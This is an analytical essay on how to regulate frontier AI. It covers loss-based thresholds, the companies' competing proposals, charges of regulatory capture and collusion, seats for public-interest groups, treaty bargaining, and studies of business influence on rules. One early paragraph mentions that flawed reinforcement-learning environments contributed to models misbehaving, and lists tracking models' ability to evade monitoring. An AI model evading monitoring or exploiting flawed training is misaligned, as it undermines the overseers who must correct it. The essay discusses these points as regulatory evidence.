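Loss doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

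A developer could also cheat by changing its training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Kaplan thinks this would cost almost nothing.

Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more likely to produce models that don't behave as people intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the practice tasks and their scoring), and Kaplan reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan also wants to track overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

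Outsiders can check part of this. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* examines models that anyone can download and whose perplexity anyone can therefore measure. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52 percent as fast as it did at the frontier of such models, with a confidence interval of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly once a cap gives companies a reason to look for other routes. But the estimate supports Kaplan's first objection and comes from someone outside both companies. Kaplan's claim that companies could cheat while giving up almost nothing is harder to test without access to a company's training runs.

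The exchange is good evidence that rules need industry knowledge. An official working alone would probably not have thought of using perplexity as a legal threshold, and one who had heard only from OpenAI might have adopted it without seeing how far reinforcement learning could get around it.

### Where each company's interest lies

Both companies gave something up by making these disclosures. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan, in discussing flawed environments, admits that Anthropic's own methods can go wrong. Crawford and Sobel's model gives some reason to take such statements seriously, since they don't obviously help the speaker.

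Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that almost all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. A limit on perplexity would leave that route open, and OpenAI knows it well. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved a lot in 2026, so the limit could also restrict the company, and it is hard to say which effect would be larger. The weakness in enforcement is clearer. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's essay a fancy "way of saying there are no limits", and Parekh notes that it names no government role, waiting period or enforcer.

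Anthropic's interest is mixed too. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out in September that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone equally tends to suit the company in front. But a capability threshold would apply first to the most capable model, which may well be Anthropic's. The company has also accepted some burdens voluntarily. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that it put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and adopted its own waiting period. That period is only 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. Anthropic could be asking for a burden it wouldn't choose to carry. It could equally be that a company can accept a long delay only if its competitors have to wait as well, which is a standard reason for having a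 law.

A regulator still can't tell from this whether the right limit is 0.75 or 0.70. Each company has its own reason to prefer one figure, and an expert with a stake in the choice can't credibly convey such a fine detail just by talking. Amodei's embedded evaluators would help more than another round of statements, because they could examine the training runs directly.

### The charges of capture and collusion

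David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its requirements are fixed costs that a large developer with a single family of models can absorb, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses use. His argument applies the barrier-to-entry theory to a specific proposal, and the economics are sound.

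The strength of the charge depends on whom the law would cover. Amodei addresses frontier models, and a law with that scope would exempt most of the small models Sacks has in mind. But it would still burden a start-up that wanted to build a frontier model. Safety advocates may also push for a wider law. VandeHei and Allen note that these advocates have long worried about small models that anyone can download and modify.

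Other parts of the plan don't fit the charge of capture well. Parekh reports that Amodei wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted the law to protect it would more likely ask for the opposite. Amodei has acknowledged that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts accusations of capture, and it is possible that the company has a motive to capture regulation. But no law has passed, so there is no policy shift to trace to the company, and the accusation would remain unproven under Carpenter and Moss's tests.

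Karpf raises the opposite objection, asking whether the industry should be allowed to "police and regulate itself" at all. Amodei says it should not, according to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. His position is therefore closer to Karpf's than Karpf's title suggests. An agency would still have to learn from the companies where to set its thresholds.

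The other objection comes from customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the developer of Grok, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Subscribers pay for products that keep getting better. If rivals agree to improve them more slowly, each can spend less without fear of losing customers, and subscribers miss out on improvements even if the companies mean well.

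The suit shows a limit to the case for private negotiation. Governments may bargain better in private, but competitors who meet privately to restrict what they produce look like a cartel. The subscribers sued over statements the companies' leaders had made in public, and a secret agreement would probably be harder to defend. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one.

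Companies could reduce the legal risk by acting separately. Kaplan says that under OpenAI's proposal, developers would "individually" use the measure and each adopt the common limits, although a court may still look closely at the fact that the limits are common. A law would remove the need for an agreement between competitors. It would also bind companies that never volunteered, and Amodei says he wants a law because every company would have to comply.

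## The view that public-interest groups need seats of their own

A regulator that depends on companies for its facts can learn roughly how strict a rule should be, but not the exact threshold. One remedy is to give a seat to someone who would notice and object if a company exaggerated. The usual candidates are civil society organisations, trade unions, communities that AI systems affect, and poorer countries that mostly use systems built elsewhere. Supporters argue that these groups know things that companies and governments don't, and that they would notice when a rule does industry a favour. They also think that people who live under a rule should have a say in it.

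### What the groups would bring

Developers know how a model performs on their tests, but the people it affects may be the first to see it fail in use. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, make this point about nursing homes. An inspector visits once a year, but residents eat there every day, so the residents know best whether a promised fix for cold meals has worked. Similarly, a welfare office might consider its fraud-detection software a success while advice centres keep meeting people whose payments the software stopped by mistake.

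Groups can also watch the negotiators. In a statement published by Müller in *Battle in Strasbourg*, AlgorithmWatch and ten other organisations told the governments negotiating the Council of Europe treaty to listen to civil society as a counterweight to narrow state interests and corporate lobbying. By Stigler's reasoning, hardly any individuals would read every draft and ask why an exemption has appeared, but a standing organisation can do so on their behalf.

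Ayres and Braithwaite call participation a democratic good in itself, and think that people who bear a risk should help decide how it is distributed. Someone who accepts this argument can support seats for affected groups even if those groups never change the text of the rules, but the argument is no reason to expect stronger rules.

Unions already vote on rules relevant to AI at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency where union and employer delegates vote alongside governments. In June 2026 the ILO adopted a convention on platform work, such as food delivery, by 406 votes to 8 with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The digital rights group Derechos Digitales (2026) reports that the convention calls for human review when an algorithm withholds pay, suspends an account or ends someone's employment.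 INSPIR, writing from the workers' side, recalls platforms arguing that their use of automated decisions should exempt them from fully respecting fundamental labour rights, an argument union delegates were there to answer. But with only eight votes against, very few employer delegates can have opposed the final text, so some of the convention's protections might have passed without the unions.

### Why a second company doesn't balance the first

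*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) extends Crawford and Sobel's model to two experts. Both know the right answer, and the second hears the first before speaking. The regulator always benefits from adding a second expert with the opposite bias, but never from adding one biased in the same direction.

The earlier example shows why. The company wants a rule 0.1 too lenient on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a consumer group knows just as much and wants the rule 0.1 too strict. The regulator can accept the company's figure unless the group objects, and accept an objection only if the group's figure is at least 0.2 lower than the company's.

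When the right value is 0.5, the company prefers 0.6 and the group prefers 0.4. If the company honestly reports 0.5, the highest figure the group can successfully propose is 0.3, which is as far from 0.4 as 0.5 is. The group gains nothing by objecting, and the regulator chooses 0.5. If the company instead reports 0.6, the group can object with 0.4 and get it. The company is then 0.2 away from its preferred rule, rather than the 0.1 it would have been had it reported honestly, so it does better to tell the truth.

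This doesn't work at the strict end of the range. When the right value is below 0.2, a successful objection would have to be below zero, so the company could exaggerate without risk. The regulator therefore learns only that the value is below 0.2 and chooses 0.1. All the remaining error comes from that band. The mean squared error is 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007, compared with 0.031 when the regulator hears only from the company.

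Suppose a second company that also wants the rule 0.1 too lenient replaces the consumer group. When the first company reports 0.6 instead of 0.5, the second confirms it because it also benefits. If the second company is less biased than the first, the regulator should listen to it instead, but still gains nothing from hearing both. Adding developers to a committee may bring more engineering labour and catch honest mistakes, but it doesn't balance the committee if they all want the rule to move the same way.

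Experts balance one another when their biases run in opposite directions, whether they work for charities or businesses. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental firms could defend the public's interest in reliable cars, and flour millers could defend its interest in cheap wheat. In AI, film studios might do the same on copyright. A non-profit that wanted the same exemption as the developers would add no balance.

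The size of the group's bias also matters. If the group wanted the rule to be 0.3 too strict, the regulator would have to require a gap of 0.6 before accepting an objection, and the error would rise to 0.018. That is still lower than if the regulator heard only the company, but much of the benefit of hearing the group would be lost.

The group also has to be well informed. In a doctoral thesis, Glynia (2022) gives both experts imperfect information and finds that the regulator can no longer learn everything. It can still learn part of the truth if the experts have opposite biases and everybody knows how unreliable their information is. A consumer group that has never seen a model's test results would struggle to tell whether the company is exaggerating them.

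### Tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite propose an arrangement they call tripartism, in which a public-interest group can see everything the regulator sees, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

They wanted regulators and companies to cooperate without the companies winning the regulators over. A regulator and a company cooperate best when the same people deal with each other year after year, because each side has future dealings to lose. But that familiarity also makes the regulator easier to capture. An agency can rotate its inspectors to prevent this, but then it loses the cooperation as well. A third party would let the relationship continue while making capture more expensive. Suppose a favour is worth 5 million dollars to a company, and winning over any one organisation costs 2 million.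 Capturing the regulator alone is profitable, but if the company also has to win over two public-interest groups, the cost rises to 6 million, which is more than the favour is worth.

The group also affects the bargaining. Suppose the law requires ten days of safety testing, the regulator asks for ten and the company offers six. If they split the difference, the company tests for eight days. If a group with as much power as the company joins and asks for 12, the parties settle halfway between the group and the company, at nine. The group would move the result further from the legal standard only by asking for more than 18 days, which is more than twice as far above the standard as the company's offer is below it. Ayres and Braithwaite think this is very unlikely.

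But this argument depends on having a legal standard to measure a group's demands against. Tripartism was designed to enforce existing rules, and its designers say that a single group would be too narrow a basis for writing new ones. When a committee is still deciding how many days to require, nobody can say whether a group that asks for 18 is correcting the company or asking for too many. Tripartism therefore suits inspecting an AI developer better than drafting a treaty.

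### Who watches the group

A company could try to capture the group as well. Adding a second watchdog to watch the first would only repeat the problem, so Ayres and Braithwaite want the group's position to be open to challenge. Its members would see the same information as its leaders and could vote them out, and rival groups could compete for the seat. Most members would never read the documents, but it would be enough if a few did and objected when something looked wrong.

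*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, argues that this underestimates how subtly interest groups exert influence. The objection has some force, because cultural capture can affect a group's staff as well as officials, and the group's members may see nothing they would call a betrayal.

The opposite worry is that the group will be too hostile and block good agreements. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that exclusion causes much of this hostility. A group that can't tell whether a company is complying has little reason to hold back, and if it can't win real concessions it has to offer its supporters symbolic victories instead. With a seat and full information, it could show them results.

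The research Ayres and Braithwaite cite on workplace safety is mixed. A comparison of 34 American states found that enforcement was less effective where workers were more involved. But it measured involvement by the number of complaints, which poor enforcement could cause. A study of joint safety committees found that managers and workers quickly agreed on most problems, but workers sometimes deferred to management when the two sides disagreed. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that weak groups are a bigger problem than zealous ones, but they admit that their case for tripartism is theoretical.

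### When consultation changes nothing

A regulator that has already decided what a rule will say can hold a consultation, change nothing and announce that 300 organisations took part. Public-interest groups that participated may then be worse off than if they had stayed away, because their names make the rule look more legitimate. *The Right to AI* (2025) calls this "participation-washing".

*The urban right to AI* (2026) applies Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation, which ranks arrangements by how much power people get rather than how many attend. It places many AI initiatives on the middle rungs, including one-off consultations and user surveys that give people no enforceable influence. Official measures can miss whether participants have influence. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) assesses whether governments have mechanisms, working or planned, for including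 civil society in AI policy, but a government could have such a mechanism and ignore everything it hears.

One answer is a duty to respond. Drafters could still reject a good proposal, but they would have to publish which proposals they accepted and why they rejected the others. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) goes further and proposes a ledger that records what people contributed and what influence it had. It points out that existing AI governance frameworks rarely tie community input to actual change.

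A duty to respond to comments could take a lot of staff time. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports that the White House received more than 8,700 comments on its AI Action Plan. At half an hour each, individual replies would take over 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Drafters would have to group similar comments and answer each argument once.

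Ayres and Braithwaite would also give public-interest groups the right to sue. They don't expect groups to sue often, since negotiating is cheaper and usually achieves more, but they think regulators won't take a group's submissions seriously unless it can.

### Whom the groups speak for

Most civil society organisations are unelected. A privacy group in Brussels may speak for its donors, its staff or a few thousand members, and people harmed by an algorithm may never have heard of it. In 2026, Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* complained that the EU had still not set up the AI Act's Advisory Forum, which is meant to give outside groups a regular channel to regulators. The letter warned that without the forum, groups need established networks and closeness to Brussels to contribute, which shuts out many that work with the most affected communities.

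Even a group with a clear membership can serve its members at other people's expense. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example of Australian car workers' unions, which joined employers to secure high tariffs that consumers paid for. A voice actors' union could likewise defend its members well by seeking to limit synthetic speech in ways disabled users wouldn't want.

How much it matters whom a public-interest group represents depends on why it has a seat. If it finds an error in a draft, or shows that a company has exaggerated, the finding is useful whoever the group represents. But if the argument for its seat is that affected people should have a say, the group has to represent those people. A group that can't show that it does has a good case for seeing drafts and speaking, but a weaker one for a vote.

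Ayres and Braithwaite would give seats only to groups with democratic constitutions, and would reassign the seats if public support shifted. They also discuss a voucher scheme in which every citizen would direct a small amount of public money to a group of their choice. The vouchers would both fund the groups and show which ones have support.

### Who pays, and how long it takes

Money already affects who attends. The consumer body ANEC has a task force of nine experts on AI standards, and ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* credits a grant from the European AI & Society Fund for the task force. If a funder loses interest, the experts may have to leave even if consumers still want them there. If a company funded such a group, it could also weaken the group's opposing bias, which is what made the group useful. Faveri and colleagues call for independent funding for civil society in a report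 that Google's philanthropic arm paid for. This doesn't make the recommendation wrong, but it shows that independent money is hard to find.

Paying public-interest groups to take part would make them less dependent on donors. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023) found that most of the experts it consulted saw prohibitive barriers to civil society taking part in European AI standards work, including the time commitment. It suggested making more groups eligible for the EU's existing funding. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), from the European consumer federation BEUC, asks for publicly funded organisations in each country. A government could favour groups that don't criticise it when it gives out public money, but vouchers would take that choice away from officials.

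Wider participation also takes time, and the public can suffer from the delay. When work on the AI Act's standards fell behind, CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked for a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed standards. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that leaving people out can also cause delays later. A company may invest in a plan it has agreed with the regulator, and an excluded group may then protest until the regulator demands something else.

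A group also doesn't have to attend every meeting. In the early 1980s one of the two authors ran the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which sat on only about fifty standards committees at a time. It asked many other committees for their drafts and minutes, and reserved the option to join them later. The drafters knew it could turn up if they neglected consumers, which gave it some influence for very little effort. This works only if the committee shares its drafts and would let the group join.

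## The view that bargaining power matters more than seats

The Australian consumer federation influenced committees it seldom attended, because the drafters knew what it could do if they ignored it. Many scholars of international politics think most influence works this way. They argue that a rule's content depends mainly on each party's outside option, meaning what it gets if it walks away from the negotiation. A party that loses little by leaving can demand a lot. Powerful parties also tend to get the best seats, so attendance may correlate with the outcome without causing it.

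### Large markets

Drezner argues in *All Politics Is Global* (2007) that governments with large internal markets write the world's regulations. A company that earns a quarter of its revenue in the EU will adapt its product to an EU rule. If it earns 0.2 percent of its revenue in a small country, it may stop selling there rather than comply with its rules. The small country therefore has little leverage, whatever its rights in a committee. In a 2007 essay for the online forum Cato Unbound, he wrote that the distribution of power "determines who has a seat at the regulating table".

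He counted two great powers, the United States and the EU, though any list would now include China. Global rules are effective when these powers agree. Otherwise, the result may be two rival sets of rules, as with genetically modified crops, or what he calls sham standards. Raustiala, replying in Cato Unbound's *Globalization and Global Governance* (2007), explains that these look like rules but are too loose and ambiguous to have any real effect. On this account, disagreement between large powers would produce a vague AI treaty even if nobody in the drafting group tried to weaken it.

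Weaker states can block a decision in an organisation where every state has a seat. Drezner thinks this gains them little, because powerful states can take the matter to another organisation, which he calls forum-shopping. After the financial crises of the 1990s, the United States and the EU wanted strict financial standards that would have been costly for banks in developing countries. The international financial institutions usually decided by consensus, so the two powers worked through a smaller club, the Financial Stability Forum.

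The hardest case for Drezner is a campaign by Oxfam and Médecins Sans Frontières to loosen patent rules on medicines to protect public health. In 2001 trade ministers in Doha adopted a declaration that seemed to give the campaigners much of what they wanted. The United States then signed bilateral trade deals with stricter patent protection, and Drezner concludes that such victories don't last. Florini, also in Cato Unbound, replied that Drezner "badly overstates his case". Even a gain that lasts only a few years can matter a great deal to people who need the drugs in those years. The argument is also hard to refute if campaigners' defeats count as evidence of state power and their victories count as temporary.

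### How consensus can hide unequal power

Any member of the World Trade Organization can formally block a decision, as could any member of its predecessor, GATT. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg, 2002) finds that members launched rounds of trade talks by following the rules, but that powerful states closed them with pressure from outside the rules. The final vote still looked equal because nobody objected. Steinberg calls this combination of equal procedure and unequal power "organized hypocrisy".

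*The Decline of Global Trade Negotiations* (Steinberg, 2009) describes how this worked in the round that created the WTO. Under GATT, each country had to offer all the others the lowest tariffs it offered anyone. Most developing countries had refused to join several of the new agreements under negotiation, including some on matters other than tariffs. In 1991 American and European negotiators agreed on a plan they called "the power play". The United States and the European Community would leave GATT and sign an almost identical treaty, and only countries that accepted the whole package would keep guaranteed access to their markets.

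A developing country could still vote against the package. Previously that had meant keeping the existing arrangement, but now it meant risking access to the world's two largest markets. The package passed by consensus.

Later events also support the view, though less clearly. The United States and Europe signed many bilateral trade deals that guaranteed their partners' access separately, so they could not repeat the threat against those countries. In the next round, developing countries vetoed a range of proposals. They had the same formal rights as before but better outside options. They had also become better organised, so the way they used their seats mattered too. By taking joint positions on a whole bundle of issues, they made it harder for anyone to win over one member with a concession on a single issue.

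*Power Politics in the WTO* (Focus on the Global South, 2003) describes intimidation, threats and bribery behind the WTO's consensus. The study, by a group critical of the WTO, is based on interviews with developing-country delegates. The delegates had reasons to explain their concessions this way, but Steinberg, a former lawyer in the US trade representative's office, gives a broadly consistent account. Strong states can also leave when they can't get their way. Goldstein and Sykes attribute the United States' informal exit from the WTO partly to frustration with consensus decisions.

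### A veto, step by step

Suppose governments are negotiating how much of the AI industry a treaty will cover, on a scale from 0 to 10. No treaty means 0. One reluctant state wants coverage of 2 and judges any outcome by its distance from 2. The others want about 8, but the treaty needs everyone's consent.

The reluctant state accepts any treaty that is at least as good for it as having none. Having no treaty is 2 units from its ideal, and so is a treaty with coverage of 4. It will accept coverage up to 4, so that is the most the ambitious majority can get. The United States was similarly reluctant to cover companies in the Council of Europe treaty, as military powers have been on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

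Adding ten observers who may speak but not vote leaves the limit at 4 if they change neither what the reluctant state wants nor what it would lose by refusing. Adding ten ambitious states with full votes wouldn't raise the limit either. But adding one more reluctant state, with an ideal of 1, would lower it to 2. Under consensus, inviting more governments can make a treaty weaker even if nearly all of them want a strong one.

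Suppose instead that the public will blame the reluctant state if it blocks the treaty, and that this blame makes refusing one unit worse for it. Refusing now leaves the state 3 units worse off than its ideal, so it accepts coverage of up to 5. A threat to its trade works the same way. If refusing instead meant losing market access worth 4 units, the state would accept coverage of 8, which is everything the majority wanted.

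The example follows *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978), which studied officials proposing a budget that voters could only accept or reject. The worse the fallback was for the voters, the more the officials could get. A better fallback reduces what the proposer can get. If a weak treaty with coverage of 1 already exists and would stay in force, the reluctant state accepts no more than 3. A weak agreement can therefore make a strong one harder to reach later.

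Drafting rights still matter within these limits. If the reluctant state writes the text and the others can only accept or reject it, that state can offer 2, and the others will accept because 2 is better than nothing. The choice of drafter can change the outcome here by up to 2 units, as much as a good deal of public blame can.

The example also assumes that nobody changes their mind. If observers persuade the reluctant state that it should want coverage of 3, then having no treaty is 3 units from what it wants, and it will accept coverage up to 6. One unit of persuasion raises the limit twice as much as one unit of blame. Those who think seats matter and those who think power matters disagree largely about how often such persuasion happens. Drezner expects governments' positions to follow from domestic interests that have invested in the existing rules, and committee speeches don't change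 those investments.

### When the reluctant state doesn't prevail

The political scientist Arild Underdal argued that when every important party must agree, cooperation goes only as far as the least enthusiastic one will accept. He called this pattern the "law of the least ambitious program." Hovi and Sprinz show in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* that it has exceptions. A state has a real veto only if the others need its participation. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, entered into force even though the United States had repudiated it.

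A lone state may also give way. In the 1980s, European talks on pollution from large combustion plants required unanimity, and the United Kingdom was the least ambitious party. Other governments, without help from any observer, compensated the countries that had sided with it. This left the United Kingdom isolated, which made refusing harder, and it then made concessions.

Changing the decision rule can have a similar effect. European negotiations on catalytic converters stalled over small cars while decisions required unanimity, and reached an ambitious result after a switch to majority voting. Hovi and Sprinz note that other factors contributed, but the case suggests that formal voting rights can matter a lot even when the participating countries stay the same.

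### What blame requires

Supporters of the bargaining view can therefore concede that observers matter when they make refusal more damaging to a state. Observers can do this only if they know who refused. If five states are equally reluctant and the public knows only that one of them objected, each may expect a fifth of the blame. Each would then accept 4.2 rather than 5.

Observers need to see earlier drafts or hear governments explain what they won't accept. The final text isn't enough, because a majority that expects a veto may never propose more than 4. Closing a drafting group could weaken a treaty in this way even if the excluded groups had nothing useful to say about the wording.

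Publicity can also backfire by encouraging the posturing that Stasavage described. If voters' approval for standing firm is worth one unit to the reluctant state, it will accept only up to 3. Whether observers should want the negotiations to be public depends on what voters at home think of the treaty, and they may have no opinion.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper studied this last problem through the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Thousands of people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but voters rarely follow the rules that govern takeovers, so legislators mostly left the subject to organised managers. His main finding, in the chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), is that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much the public cares about an issue.

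On this view, industry's influence depends on more than how many seats it holds. In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper says that leaving a decision to a committee of experts, many of them appointed by companies, favours business, and that nobody is likely to challenge this when the issue is obscure. If newspapers start covering the committee, the same experts may get much less of what they want. General interest in AI won't have this effect on a technical annex that no newspaper covers.

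Public attention doesn't always hurt companies. Swiss businesses lost public votes on immigration and executive pay, but helped defeat an inheritance tax by arguing that it would kill small and medium-sized firms. An observer group that makes a dispute public still has to persuade people.

### Business power outside the room

Companies can't veto a treaty, but they can change what a government loses by insisting on a strict rule. The most basic way is through investment. Culpepper describes how Ireland built its economy around American technology companies, so that every Irish government had to consider their demands, including in EU negotiations. The companies in turn relied on Irish tax policy. Companies' leverage also varies by industry. Hungary's government punished foreign banks with heavy taxes while it kept its bargains with German carmakers. An AI developer whose data centres a government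 badly wants is probably in a position closer to the carmakers' than the banks'.

A company can also threaten to withhold a product, and the threat is more credible when withholding would cost it less than complying. If a developer makes 500 million dollars a year in Europe and a new rule would cost it 60 million, it would lose far more by leaving than by complying. A threat to delay one model is more believable because a delay costs less than leaving. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Euronews, 2026) describes a study that linked data protection rules to slower releases of language models. Such delays may reflect real legal work rather than pressure, but officials have trouble telling the two apart because they don't know the company's costs.

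The EU also has a large market to bargain with. In September 2026, it told developers to prove that their systems were safe if they wanted to operate there, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms*. Withholding a model may not free a company from the law, because the AI Act may cover models never released to the public, as Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

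Pressure through a home government can be much heavier, because a government can threaten industries unrelated to AI. In July 2026 President Trump promised new tariffs on the EU in retaliation for a $1 billion fine on Google (South China Morning Post, *Trump vows fresh tariffs on EU*, 2026). That week American lawmakers had asked for a trade investigation into the EU's laws on digital markets and online services (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). A European carmaker facing tariffs then has a reason to lobby for weaker technology rules, although it otherwise has no interest in them.

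It isn't clear how well such pressure works. A month earlier Trump had threatened 100 percent tariffs on countries that tax digital services, and Brussels didn't give way (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). SOMO, a Dutch group critical of corporate power, describes the pressure as working in *Innovation or irrelevance*, its account of technology lobbying, but also says that EU institutions have so far kept defending their digital laws. None of these threats was mainly about AI, and a government may make them for its own reasons, without any company asking.

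Companies can also lobby for changes after a law has been written. SOMO reports that in the first half of 2025, after the AI Act had become law, large technology companies met senior European Commission staff more than once per working day, most often about AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, which SOMO attributes to the lobbying. The missing technical standards gave the Commission another reason for the delay, so the meetings alone don't show that companies caused it.

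The decision rule affects how easily this kind of pressure can change a finished text. Hovi and Sprinz point out that when states need consensus both to adopt a rule and to change it, the rule's keenest supporter can block any attempt to weaken it. The EU amends most of its laws by qualified majority, so no single government could have preserved the AI Act's original dates.

### What would count against the view

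The bargaining view predicts that similar states with similar interests will write much the same text regardless of who else takes part. If the text changed when only participation had changed, that would be evidence against this view.

Some evidence from private standards bodies points that way. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011) summarises research for which Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed more than two thousand companies and held over two hundred interviews. They found that American interests tended to win in international accounting standards and European interests in product standards. Economic power can't easily explain this, since both sides had huge markets. Büthe and Mattli attribute it to domestic organisation, which let the winners hear about new proposals early and present a united position. Europe had the institutions for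 this in product standards, and the United States had them in finance.

This is a serious problem for the view that market size decides everything, but a less serious one for Drezner's broader claim. Both winners were great powers, and the study doesn't show a small country or a consumer group beating either of them. Accounting and product standards also differ in many ways besides who took part.

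A better test would follow one committee that started admitting or excluding observers partway through its work, while its member governments and their aims stayed the same. Even that test could mislead, because governments usually have a reason for changing who may attend. If they excluded observers because they had already decided to weaken the text, the exclusion and the weaker text would have the same cause.

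## Statistical evidence on whether rules move towards business

Statistical studies cover dozens of rules at once, which makes it easier to tell a pattern from a coincidence than it would be with a single case, such as one committee that changed who could attend. Most of these studies look at written comments, the weakest form of participation, because governments publish comments and researchers can count them.

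### Business comments on American rules

American agencies write most federal regulations through a procedure called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment in writing, and the agency must consider the comments before it issues the final rule. Researchers therefore have both versions of the rule and a record of what commenters asked for.

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It concluded that business commenters, but not others, influenced the content of final rules, a result earlier studies had not found. Business also had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

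These were obscure rules from four agencies, with about 42 comments each. Businesses sent more than 57 percent of the comments and public-interest groups 6 percent. Culpepper's work on quiet politics would predict that business does well in such cases, so the result may not apply to rules that make the news. Susan Webb Yackee (2006), in *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations*, similarly found that attention from Congress limited the influence of interest groups in a study of 40 rules.

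Business may also have had better arguments. If a proposal requires equipment that nobody makes, every affected company will complain, and a sensible agency will change the text. Some agencies seem to respond to the quality of comments. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) found that the SEC, the American financial regulator, responded more to high-quality comments from members of Congress, but not more to powerful members. However, it counted a citation in the final rule as a response, and a citation may mean little. A study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, described in *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao 2026), found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no matching change to the text.

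Research by Maraam Dwidar, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, suggests that agencies are especially likely to change rules for coalitions of different kinds of organisation. This fits Krishna and Morgan's model, in which an official learns more from experts with opposite biases than from experts who want the same thing.

Fan and Yao think comparing whole rules is too crude. They split environmental rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, and used a language model to match 70,075 comments from 36 rulemakings to the obligations they addressed. The agency revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest.

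That pattern could arise without influence, because some rulemakings have more comments and more revisions than others. Within a single rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.87. Comments may therefore have had a large effect or none. Most revisions concerned obligations that no commenter had addressed, so the agency must often have had other reasons to change its text. The study provides little evidence about business in particular, because its classification of commenters as organisations or individuals was based on guesses from the titles of submissions.

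### Contacts before the proposal

Agencies have often talked to companies for years before they ask for comments. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, studied 90 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. For each rule, law students went through the agency's records, which list letters, calls and meetings with outside groups.

The EPA took almost four years on average to publish a proposal. In that time it had 84 informal contacts per rule with industry, 9 with state regulators and 0.7 with public-interest groups. Formal requests for information led to another 86 written exchanges with industry. The EPA did not have to record these contacts, so the true numbers may be higher.

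Industry then sent 81 percent of the comments on the published proposals. Public-interest groups sent 4 percent and commented on fewer than half of the rules. The EPA made about 13 significant changes per rule, and 83 percent of those changes weakened the rule. The agency rejected about a third of the requests to weaken a rule and more than half of the requests to strengthen one.

The number of weakening changes rose with the number of industry comments (correlation 0.56). But changes in industry's favour also rose with the number of comments from public-interest groups, which presumably had not asked for them. Wagner and colleagues attribute this to both sides commenting more on the same rules. A long, contested rule probably attracts more comments from everyone and has more clauses to change, so the correlation doesn't show that industry comments caused the changes.

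The measurements have other problems. The EPA usually doesn't say in its summaries who asked for a change, so the study assumed that industry had made every request to weaken a rule. It counted changes without measuring how important they were. The student coders often disagreed, particularly about changes that strengthened a rule, where the reliability score was only 0.36.

Wagner and colleagues doubt another objection, that the EPA may have expected pressure and proposed stricter rules than it wanted so that it could give some ground. Courts judge each objection to a rule separately, so an agency that can't justify a strict clause risks losing in court even if the rule as a whole is a fair compromise. The agency also can't predict how many comments it will get.

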